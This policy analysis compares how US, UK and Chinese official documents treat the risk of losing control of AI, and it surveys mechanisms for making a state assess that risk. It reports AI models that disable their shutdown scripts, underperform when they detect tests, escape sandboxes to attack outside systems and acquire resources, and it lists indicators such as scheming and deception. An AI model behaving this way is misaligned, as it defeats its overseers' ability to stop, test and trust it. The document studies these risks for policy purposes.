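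*Transforming American Biosecurity*, a Federation of American Scientists policy paper that discusses a 2026 bill, argues that no American government body has a primary mandate to prevent biological threats at home, and it supports a consolidated office for that purpose. The intelligence agencies, by contrast, already have a National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center, which leads their work on foreign biological threats.

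## What government documents on AI say about losing control of it

American intelligence agencies may assess dangers from American AI, although no law instructs them to. Their public threat assessments show how far they have used that freedom. Other official texts, from Washington, London and Beijing, show what governments with different mandates and politics have written about the same hazard. Five questions make the texts comparable:

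- Do the authors discuss a rival's AI?
- Do they name loss of control of systems that their own country builds or uses?
- Do they estimate how likely or how serious it would be?
- Do they make an office responsible and give it money?
- Do they set conditions under which work must stop?

| Text or mandate | Rival's AI | Loss of control at home | Estimate | Office and money | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
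| U.S. national security memorandum, October 2024 | Yes, as competitors | In part | No | An office, no new money | For some uses only |
| U.S. threat assessment, March 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| U.S. institute's new mandate, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | An office | No |
| U.S. AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | In part | No | Offices, no sums | No |
| U.S. threat assessment, March 2026 | Yes | In general terms | No | No | No |
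| UK institute's mandate and research, 2025 | No | Yes | Of capabilities only | Yes | No |
| Chinese safety frameworks, 2024–26 | Only as a threat to supplies | Yes | No | Duties for developers, no budget | None for development |

A "no" in the last two columns is a weak criticism of an intelligence report, because intelligence analysts cannot fund an office or halt a programme, but it is a stronger criticism of a policy plan.

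### The American threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, arranges threats "by actor or perpetrator". Drug cartels and terrorists come first, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This arrangement has no natural place for a misaligned American AI system, because such a system has no perpetrator. The chapters on China and Russia present AI as a rival's capability. They describe a Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, probable Chinese military plans to use language models for fake news and cyberattacks, and Russian forgeries of video and audio.

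The agencies did discuss a possible accident that year, but at another country's facility, as in the earlier reports on Russian nuclear safety. ODNI reported that the CIA now thought a research-related origin of COVID-19 more likely than a natural one, which could mean an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) arranged most of its report by type of threat and gave AI its own section. The report calls it essential that humans "maintain control of the machines" and adds that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering before wide deployment to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy". Americans can do that engineering only on systems they build or buy, so the warning must apply at least partly to their own systems.

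The director went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she warned of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She did not specify whose machines she meant, so her description could fit an enemy's drone or an American model that had escaped its operators.

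These sentences probably refute the charge that the 2026 documents omit loss of control, though only just. Neither text explains how people might lose control, says how likely that is, or mentions systems that pursue unintended aims. Gabbard usually introduced the intelligence community's judgements with "the IC assesses", and the written report grades many forecasts with words such as "probably" and "almost certainly". The remarks about human control have no such label, so they read as advice rather than as an assessment.

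The two editions are the closest the American record comes to a comparison of the same office at different times. Both describe China's ambition to lead in AI. The 2026 edition also stresses America's "first-mover advantage", and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent than in the two previous years. The agencies therefore began to mention human control in the same edition in which they wrote more about competition in AI. If discussion of a rival simply displaced discussion of the hazard, we would not expect both to increase together. But the comparison is far from controlled, because AI had advanced a good deal in twelve months and the new arrangement by topic made room for a hazard without an enemy.

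The charge of discounting is more plausible against the 2026 text. Right after the pages on AI, the U.S. Intelligence Community discusses quantum computers that could break today's encryption. It acknowledges that no country has built one and that the timing is unclear, but still explains what such a computer would do, which kinds of data it would expose and what sort of encryption would resist it. It also forecasts that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, although the report is mainly about the coming year. So a danger can be uncertain or years away and still be included in the assessment.

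Part of this difference has an innocent explanation. Mathematicians have known since 1994 how a large quantum computer could break common forms of encryption, while researchers still disagree about whether or how an AI system would escape control. The agencies also have long experience counting missiles. Still, they could have described the disagreement over AI in a paragraph, as they did for the origin of COVID-19.

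Gabbard's one concrete example of harmful AI was misuse. She told the senators that in August 2025 "cyber actors" had used an AI tool to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One called this operation "China-run", but her published statement names no country. The details closely match a case that the American developer Anthropic disclosed that month, in which a criminal had used its Claude Code tool against at least 17 organisations. If it was the same case, the dangerous tool was American, but a listener could easily have thought mainly about China.

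### Two administrations on the same race

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 was largely about keeping America's lead in AI. It also directed the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, to seek within 180 days voluntary tests of at least two of the most capable models before their release. The tests would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, but also whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

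Testing whether a model can attack a computer without help is close to a test for loss of control, and closer than anything in the threat assessments. But a model with that ability may use it only when somebody asks, so the tests would reveal more about what a system *could* do than about whether it would do it against its operators' wishes. The memorandum could not provide funding, which only Congress can grant. A framework issued with it did set one firm limit, forbidding agencies to use AI to remove people from presidential decisions on nuclear weapons, but that limit does not specify when a developer must stop work.

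The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that America is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Yet it includes a short section on research into interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. The plan concedes that even experts poorly understand how the most capable systems work inside. It proposes a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, with help from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation.

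The plan justifies this research on the grounds that unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so it treats unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to adoption. The research could still reduce the danger of losing control, since a method that reveals a model's real aims is useful whatever the motive for funding it. But the plan's list of national security risks for the institute to evaluate covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security vulnerabilities, and leaves out the autonomous behaviour that Biden had wanted the institute to test. The word "alignment" appears in a proposal to check whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, which is unrelated to misalignment in the sense used here.

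Biden and Trump both presented AI as a contest that America had to win, but only Biden asked for tests of autonomy. This suggests that framing AI as a race does not by itself determine whether officials look for the risk of losing control. Their attitude to regulation seems to matter at least as much. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his Action Plan promises to remove "onerous" rules. McDonald reached a similar conclusion about terrorism and climate change. However, the race language also became harsher, from keeping a lead in Biden's text to achieving dominance in Trump's, so the comparison weakens the claim that emergency framings lead officials to neglect self-inflicted risk but does not refute it.

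### The renamed institutes

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's new mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It must also assess American and foreign AI systems, and look for hidden "malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems.

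The word "demonstrable" sets a higher standard of proof for loss of control, the less familiar danger. A hacker's use of a model is easy to demonstrate, but nobody has seen loss of control at its worst, and everyone would like to prevent it from happening even once. The mandate therefore comes close to discounting as defined earlier, because it treats foreign models as suspect for covert behaviour but requires risks at home to be demonstrated. In September 2025 the centre reported that agents built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were about 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. This was a useful finding about foreign technology, but it concerned vulnerability to outsiders, which is different from a model acting on its own aims.

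Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name and these priorities gave good reason to expect that a focus on security would displace self-inflicted risk from the institute's work.

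The institute continued its work on the subject and in some respects expanded it. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission, including obtaining money and computing power and copying the model's weights. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, with partners that included the Canadian government's institute and several companies. Its December 2025 report on trends found that the best models' success rate in tests of self-replication skills had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The institute also studied "control" methods, which are meant to prevent harm even when a model is misaligned.

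The British case is strong evidence that a security label does not in itself produce neglect, but it is weaker evidence about crash programmes. The British government is not trying to build superintelligence before China does, and most of the models its institute tests come from American companies, so Britain loses little by finding fault with them. The government has named the hazard, measured parts of it and paid for research, but the institute depends on developers for early access and has no legal power to block a release.

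### China's safety frameworks

TC260, a national committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, produced China's fullest official statement on AI safety under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) appeared on 9 September 2024, ten weeks before the American commission on China called for a Manhattan-style programme. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the committee would not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In the 2025 edition, the committee added that a sudden "leap" in the system's intelligence might come first, and included a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

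In those editions, loss of control was one remote possibility in a long list. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, reported it alongside falling demand for labour and data centres' strain on electricity, land and water.

The September 2026 edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, is more concrete. A boxed passage on unintended autonomous behaviour cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled their shutdown scripts. It also describes models that recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The committee concludes that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can interrupt a model or trust safety tests. The preface warns that AI is starting to accelerate its own development and asks whether the speed and direction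 of that development could exceed human control.

TC260 treats these as flaws in the technology, in the same part of the document as invented facts, biased algorithms and badly labelled data. A few pages later, the committee accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to maliciously cut off the world's AI supply chain. In Corry's terms, it applies threat logic to foreign restrictions and risk logic to misbehaving models, so concern about hostile foreign countries has not displaced concern about domestic hazards, even within one document.

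The framework lacks force. It calls innovation the first priority, and it commits to measures matched to graded levels of risk but sets no level at which development must stop. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, but a standards committee cannot pass laws or provide a budget.

Other Chinese bodies have begun to turn the principles into rules. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users must keep the final decision. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that officials are also drafting a compulsory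 national safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told CNA it would be the first in the world.

China has made its AI industry wait for regulation before, even though it was behind in the technology. In 2023, according to CNA, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI. But those rules mainly concerned what chatbots might tell people, including about politics, and the data used to train them. The government might not delay a product over fears about the AI's own aims.

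The frameworks don't establish that China takes self-inflicted risk more seriously than the United States. The Communist Party dislikes anything it cannot control, so a warning about disobedient machines is politically safe in Beijing. The English edition of the framework also presents China as a responsible power to foreign readers. And earlier evidence suggested that Beijing has probably not begun a crash programme for superintelligence, so it gives up little by acknowledging the hazard. The frameworks do show that a state can describe a foreign power as malicious and still write about losing control of its own technology. It is less clear whether a state would keep doing so while hurrying to beat that power.

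The Chinese government divides this work between offices, as the American government does. On 13 September 2026, the day before the new framework came out, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article about the dangers of AI to China's critical infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, he singled out Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chen, who is in charge of foreign threats, wrote about foreign models, while a standards committee dealt with hazards in the technology itself. Readers who compared Chen's article with an American safety framework, or the Chinese framework with an American threat assessment, would wrongly attribute to the two countries a difference that exists between offices within each government.

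### The incidents of 2026 and how governments reacted

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. No government or criminal had ordered it. The following month, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also got past the restrictions of a test environment. These failures were small compared with the catastrophes that worry Rendall and colleagues, and people could still stop the systems. But they gave officials the demonstration some had wanted of agents exceeding their authority.

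Chinese regulators responded in their own documents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later the new framework included the same kind of incident, without naming the companies involved.

In mid-September the heads of three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, called for slower development of the most capable systems. President Trump was unmoved. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that America would stay ahead of China. They also cite a *New York Times* report of 14 September; according to its headline, he said that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. This is the clearest recent case of a leader answering a warning about American systems by pointing to competition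 with China. He had opposed regulation of AI for years, so his public use of this argument does not show that fear of China formed his opinion.

Chinese state media also responded to the warnings by focusing on their country's rival. According to CNA, *China Daily* called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve their country's dominance, and compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. *Global Times* wrote of a "Cold War playbook" and argued that shutting China out of AI would *increase* the risk of losing control, because each side would have to learn from its own mistakes. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering".

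Guo's tone had changed by the next day. In remarks carried by ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and pointed to the new framework. The same week, *China Daily* published *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Chinese officials still recognized the hazard, but rivalry made them suspicious of an American proposal to address it. That suspicion could be as serious as forgetting the hazard if the remedy requires both countries to slow down. It is also understandable, since a slowdown that began while Chinese companies were behind could make America's lead permanent.

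Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether that gap meant Chinese AI was not advanced enough to encounter the risks that worried Americans. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column (Thorbecke, 2026), reports that he suggested Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, though he also acknowledged a need for balance. The column cites the analyst Zilan Qian, who argues that many Westerners underestimate Chinese progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. An American official who searched Chinese papers for "recursive self-improvement" might miss some of this work.

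Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject at their summit in Washington in late September. Xi said, as he had at a conference in Shanghai in July, that AI must stay under human control. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting incidents involving AI. It is the first arrangement between them that could cover accidents with no attacker, but Thorbecke points out that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong. Each government would have to learn of the accident from its own companies and then be willing to admit it. The other side would also have to answer, and Beijing declined a call from the Pentagon during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon in American airspace. Another round of talks is due by November 2026, according to Axios.

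Gizmodo reported in early October that Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". His appointment could fill a gap in the table by giving one senior official responsibility for the most capable systems. It could also extend the existing pattern, because his office specialises in foreign threats. Its effect depends largely on whether the new body's orders cover the behaviour of American models and whether its staff can see the developers' test results. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed with Trump a few days earlier does not settle either point.

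### Other reasons for official silence

An official who never mentions loss of control may think it improbable. White House advisers have dismissed imminent AGI as a distraction. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that "existential" risks from AI were speculative. They wanted governments to judge military AI by the established methods of safety engineering. In their view, an official who ignored escaping superintelligence and insisted on reliable targeting software would have the right priorities.

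Doubt about superintelligence cannot explain every omission, however. The commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 evidently believed that such a system was possible, and they still recommended no safeguards. Such doubt also does not excuse neglecting more ordinary failures. Khlaaf and Myers West do not accept the scenario that most supporters of the neglect claim fear, but they accept a good part of the claim. They think that talk of an arms race is lowering the standards for military AI, and that this could leave American forces with systems that are unsafe and easy to exploit.

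Opposition to regulation is easier to test as an explanation because it should also affect subjects other than AI safety. In 2024 the leaders of American intelligence spoke at length about AI and election interference. Defense One found no meaningful mention of it in the 2026 report or at the Senate hearing, after two years in which Republicans and the Trump administration had dismantled programmes against disinformation. A framing built around enemies should have kept the subject in, because AI-made propaganda is a threat from hostile foreign actors. The omission suggests that the assessment also reflects what the administration prefers not to regulate or discuss. The same preference could explain why loss of control gets only a sentence or two.

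Lobbying is harder to separate from sincere belief, but September 2026 provided a partial test. For years companies had used the Chinese threat to argue against restrictions. If officials had been silent about loss of control mainly because the companies wanted them to be, they should have become more willing to discuss it when three leading companies changed their minds. Trump's first response was to dismiss the appeals, which counts against the simplest form of the lobbying explanation. But a few weeks is a short time in government, and not every company had changed its position. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August had stressed the importance of actions that speed up American innovation and slow "geopolitical rivals". Companies may also have taught officials to think in terms of a race, and officials can keep a belief after those who first promoted it have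 dropped it.

No source in the table gives an overall estimate of the risk of losing control, including the White House under two presidents, a Chinese committee that openly discusses the subject, and a British institute that studies it full time. These bodies have little in common politically, so fear of a rival is a poor explanation for the omission. A better explanation is that nobody knows how to produce the estimate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by researchers from many countries, lists methods for assessing the risk among the problems still to work on. Even the definition of losing control is unsettled. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared definitions from AI and from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety, then proposed three degrees of its own, which it calls "deviation", "bounded"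 loss of control and "strict" loss of control.

The lack of numbers can be overcome. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped to found the analysis of nuclear risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union. As Khlaaf and Myers West recount, he proposed limiting the danger from nuclear power to about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, the level of risk that people accept in daily life. Engineers could then judge whether a particular design was safe enough. He also insisted that experts should only measure a risk, and that democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. His career is a counterexample to the broadest form of the neglect claim, since a veteran of a crash programme helped to hold his own country's technology to a safety standard. The counterexample is imperfect because the race with the Soviet Union was over weapons,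 not power stations.

No government in the table has a general rule for halting AI development either. Lack of measurement explains less here, because a rule can rest on an observed event, such as a model disabling its own shutdown script, without anyone estimating a probability. Governments have avoided such rules whether or not they frame AI as a race, probably because all of them would lose a lot by stopping. An American government worried about China has a further reason to avoid them, but Britain's example suggests that it would hesitate even without that worry.

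### What the public record cannot settle

In most of these comparisons, several things changed at once. The American institute got a new name, a new mandate and a new president within five months. The threat assessment got a new format in a year when AI had also changed. Two upcoming comparisons should be somewhat cleaner. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission normally reports in November, and the intelligence agencies are due to give Congress another assessment in 2027. Both will write under the same president, with the same rival, after a summer in which American AI agents broke into other people's computers. If they describe foreign AI at length but omit those break-ins, doubt and lack of evidence will be much less convincing excuses. If they discuss the break-ins in detail, the claim that emergency framings neglect self-inflicted risk will have failed a fair test.

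Published documents contain only what officials chose to release. The U.S. Intelligence Community offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", which could include a careful study of loss of control, or a far more alarming account of Chinese AI that doesn't mention American systems. China's internal discussions are even less visible, and a framework with an English edition is unlikely to include what the Chinese military thinks of its own models.

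Readers also cannot tell from a final text why something is missing. An analyst may have drafted three pages on misaligned systems that were cut because a superior disliked the subject, a colleague thought it belonged to the Commerce Department, or the document was too long. Outsiders may have to wait for declassified records to find out, as with the Soviet missile estimates. The most informative records would be deleted passages, minutes that show who objected to them, and correspondence between officials and developers after an incident. Interviews with former staff could supply some of this sooner, though people who leave an agency unhappy are more likely to talk than those who thought it was doing its job.

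## Ways to make a state assess the dangers of its own programme

Congress could add a sentence to the law to require intelligence agencies to assess American AI systems. It tried something similar with weapons from 1975, when it required officials who asked for money to build a major weapon to report how the weapon might affect arms control.

### Arms control impact statements, 1975–94

The duty grew out of complaints about the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), a small federal agency founded in 1961. By 1974 Congress felt that ACDA had lost influence over weapons policy. In November 1975 it required "a complete statement analyzing the impact" on arms control to accompany budget requests for:

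- nuclear weapons, and the vehicles and facilities meant mainly to deliver them
- any other arms programme expected to cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year
- any other weapons system or technology that the National Security Council, on ACDA's advice, thought might significantly affect arms control

*Statements That Analyze Effects of Proposed Programs on Arms Control Need Improvement* (Staats, 1977) reviewed the first two years of these statements for the GAO, which Staats headed. The statements were supposed to weigh good effects against bad ones. A weapon would be rated well if it made forces less vulnerable or was easy to verify, and badly if it encouraged an arms race. Most of this concerned other countries' reactions, but ACDA's aims also included reducing the chance that an accident would start a war.

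The duty addressed a gap in mandates, because weapons officials saw arms control as someone else's work. One told the auditors that ACDA "has their job to do and we have ours".

The law did not specify who would write the statements. An earlier bill would have authorised ACDA to write them, according to a letter from the Department of Defense (1975). The agencies decided that the Defense Department and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which developed nuclear warheads, would draft statements on their own programmes. ACDA would comment, and the National Security Council would settle disputes. ACDA accepted this partly because it relied on the other two for information and did not want to become their public critic.

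Congress received the first statements in August 1976, after it had authorised that year's defence budget. It received 16, although an ACDA official estimated that about 70 programmes qualified. Most were one paragraph long and emphasised the weapon's advantages. The following year, neither drafting agency had proposed a text by November, so a member of the National Security Council's staff wrote first drafts of the Defense Department's statements from ACDA's internal analyses. Congress received 26 statements of a few paragraphs each and a list of 76 other programmes that supposedly had no obvious effect on arms control. The Congressional Research Service thought roughly half of these needed a statement.

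Defense officials told Staats's auditors that they disclosed as little as possible because they feared critics would use the information against them. One complained that Congress had asked his department to shoot itself in the foot and was now annoyed that it hadn't. Others dismissed the exercise as a "paper drill", a description Staats considered an excuse for poor work.

The agencies also read the law narrowly. They limited "negotiations" to talks already under way, so a statement could leave out a treaty that the weapon might later make impossible. They took "weapons" in "weapons systems or technology" to apply to both nouns, which exempted civilian nuclear research with military uses. They wanted to exempt most early research because it had no definite application yet, though ACDA argued that designs were easiest to change at this stage. Agencies could also have avoided the requirement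 by splitting a programme into parts below the cost thresholds, but Staats found no deliberate case of this.

The duty made ACDA's job harder in some respects. Defense officials who used to answer questions by telephone began to insist on meetings, and sometimes let ACDA's analysts read a document but not take notes. ACDA could appeal but rarely did, because it needed the Defense Department's goodwill for matters it thought more important, such as treaty negotiations.

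Having ACDA write the statements itself might not have made them much more critical. Staats compared ten of ACDA's internal analyses with the versions sent to Congress and found the internal ones longer and more detailed, but not much more analytical. Only a few contained additional criticisms. A formally independent body may still write cautiously if its evidence comes from the agency it is judging. Staats nevertheless favoured a larger role for ACDA, which agreed to prepare most of the next set.

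In 1978 the U.S. Congress allowed one statement to cover a group of related programmes, and required an unclassified version of any secret statement. It also closed the civilian loophole by changing the disputed phrase to "technology with potential military application or weapons systems", as the U.S. Code records. Coverage was still poor. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) counted 300 budget items that met the criteria, about half of which were missing from that year's submission. ACDA had judged some of the missing items insignificant and overlooked others, and the Department of Energy had not given it complete budget papers.

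Outsiders did find the statements useful. In March 1979, the Federation of American Scientists published extracts from them in a newsletter opposing the planned MX missile, *Both Hawks and Doves Should Insist on Reductions of MIRVed ICBMs*, and promised readers "revealing insights" into the momentum of the arms race. Defense officials had expected this, but informing debate was one of the duty's purposes.

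In *Un-Repeal*, Koplow calls the statements a "conspicuous failure" that took a great deal of staff time and hardly ever changed a decision. Congress repealed the duty to produce them in April 1994, and Koplow wants to revive it in a modified form.

### Why environmental statements lasted

Congress modelled the duty on environmental impact statements, which federal agencies have had to write since 1970. Koplow notes that these quickly became routine and that governments around the world copied them.

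One difference was whether courts could enforce the duty. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to consider environmental harm properly when it licensed reactors. The arms control law, by contrast, barred courts from enforcing its duty, so an agency that sent Congress a single favourable paragraph might get a letter of complaint but did not risk a lawsuit. That bar remained until Congress repealed the duty itself.

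Court enforcement has limits for a security programme. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental statement that would reveal whether it planned to store nuclear weapons at a site in Hawaii. In May 2025 the Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what environmental statements should cover. These statements also focus on physical surroundings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Environmental Assessment Reveals New Details About the Air Force’s ICBM Replacement Plan* reports that the Air Force's plan for new intercontinental missiles required an environmental statement, a type of document that covers water supplies, transport and air quality. The law no longer requires a similar study of what the missiles will do to arms control. An AI data centre could likewise pass an environmental review that did not assess the model inside it.

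### Attacks and accidents in one register

Attacks and accidents are easier to compare when the same officials score both. The British government does this in its National Security Risk Assessment, a classified exercise that it publishes in shortened form as the National Risk Register. The 2023 edition listed 89 risks, including terrorist attacks, floods, civil nuclear accidents and the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory.

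For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event. They score its likelihood and its effects, such as deaths and economic damage, each from one to five and plot the result on a grid. This helps them assess dangers that involve no enemy, because they score a laboratory leak in the same way as a bombing. The comparison isn't perfect, since they estimate the likelihood of an attack over two years and that of an accident over five.

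The weak point of a risk register is the choice of scenario, because officials can include a danger and score it honestly but still mislead people if the scenario is wrong. Britain's 2017 register rated an influenza pandemic as the most severe risk, but its scenario for a new infectious disease assumed up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000 people there. In 2024 the official inquiry criticised the reliance on single worst-case scenarios and recommended planning for a wider range.

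In the 2023 register, AI had no scenario of its own. The government classed it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem that builds gradually, and gave disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of possible harm. Since July 2025, a separate publication has covered chronic risks. The chronic category makes sense for an ageing population or antimicrobial resistance, but a system that escapes its operators' control could do its damage in days. Without an acute scenario, AI does not appear on the same grid as risks such as a terrorist attack.

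The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 also covers intentional and accidental dangers together. It requires the secretary of homeland security to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years, including those from emerging technologies. RAND carried out the first assessment and published it in October 2024. It covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes.

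RAND's researchers expected the danger from AI to grow over the next decade. They mainly discussed how AI could worsen other hazards, for example by making a pandemic or a nuclear crisis more likely, but they also considered that people might lose power to AI systems. They thought the likelihood was too uncertain to estimate reliably, whereas for asteroids and volcanoes they could draw on astronomical and geological records.

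The American assessment describes the hazard more plainly than the British register, but a department could satisfy the law without examining any American programme. It could study AI as a worldwide trend without identifying which company is training which model, or who could stop it. The law also requires a new assessment only every ten years, an interval that suits slow-changing risks such as volcanoes better than AI.

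### Net assessment

Net assessment could cover dangers that depend on both a state's own programme and its rival's. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015, had his staff compare American and Soviet forces, budgets, habits and long-term trends, and look for differences that one side could use. American bombers, for example, were valuable partly because they drove the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence. The office diagnosed the competition and mostly left recommendations to others.

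For AI, a net assessment could supply the figures assumed in the earlier hypothetical comparison of a fast and a careful programme. The assessors would estimate America's lead in months, the delay from a longer safety test, and the chance that the rival would finish an unsafe system during that delay. If the lead is 12 months, the government could probably run a three-month test and stay ahead. If it is two months, the choice is harder, but the government at least knows what it is choosing between.

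Net assessors usually look for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They could report that American models are vulnerable to theft or sabotage but overlook the risk that a model might harm its owners without any enemy involvement. Whoever commissions the assessment would have to ask them to cover that risk. Secrecy is another limitation, since most of Marshall's studies were classified and few people could challenge them.

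The office also had no protection from its superiors. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered it closed and asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities. An older body, which had estimated what a nuclear war would do to both superpowers, was also shut down in 1965. A president or defense secretary who dislikes such comparisons can stop them without changing any law.

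### Warning signs of loss of control

Intelligence agencies already have a method for anticipating dangers, called indications and warning. Analysts list in advance what an enemy would probably do before an attack, such as moving fuel or recalling soldiers from leave, and then watch for it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, applies this method to AI. A misaligned system is hard to present as a threat because visible evidence is lacking, so the paper gives officials signs to watch for, comparable to troop movements.

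They separate an *indicator*, which is behaviour that would in theory point to loss of control, from an *indication*, which is a documented case of it. Their seven indicators are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other aims while appearing aligned
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable users
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without permission
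- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that worked in training but does harm in a new situation
- drift, a gradual loss of alignment while a system is in use

The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators seen in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
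| 3 | Multiple incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, research or commercial use, but concede that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. These statements are compatible because a model can lie in a test without escaping anyone's control. Military analysts could study how past wars began, but nobody has observed the whole sequence leading to a catastrophic loss of control. The seven indicators may be the wrong ones, or too common to serve as a warning.

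Indicator lists can also confirm what their users already fear. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told its officers in Western capitals to look for signs of preparation for a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government offices and changes at blood banks. Officers reported such things even when they didn't believe an attack was coming, and their reports added to the alarm in Moscow. An AI safety office might likewise exaggerate ordinary software errors, though in a crash programme the pressure to understate dangers would probably be stronger.

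Officials could evade the scale by exploiting the boundary between testing and ordinary use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 started out in a test. An official who wanted a low warning level could call this an evaluation gone wrong, while another could point to the harm to an outside company and argue for a much higher level. The scale would be harder to manipulate if it depended on whether a system had exceeded its permissions and reached outsiders, whether or not it started in a test.

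### Emergency plans

Somebody also has to know what to do when the warning comes. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and developers had no common framework for recognising such an incident and no clear threshold at which it should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with few checks by outsiders, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

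Somani and colleagues' proposals address inaction more than omission. Governments and developers would agree on a definition and detection criteria. Developers would set rules for escalating a warning, practise them and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. The proposals also suggest that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and similar defences may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

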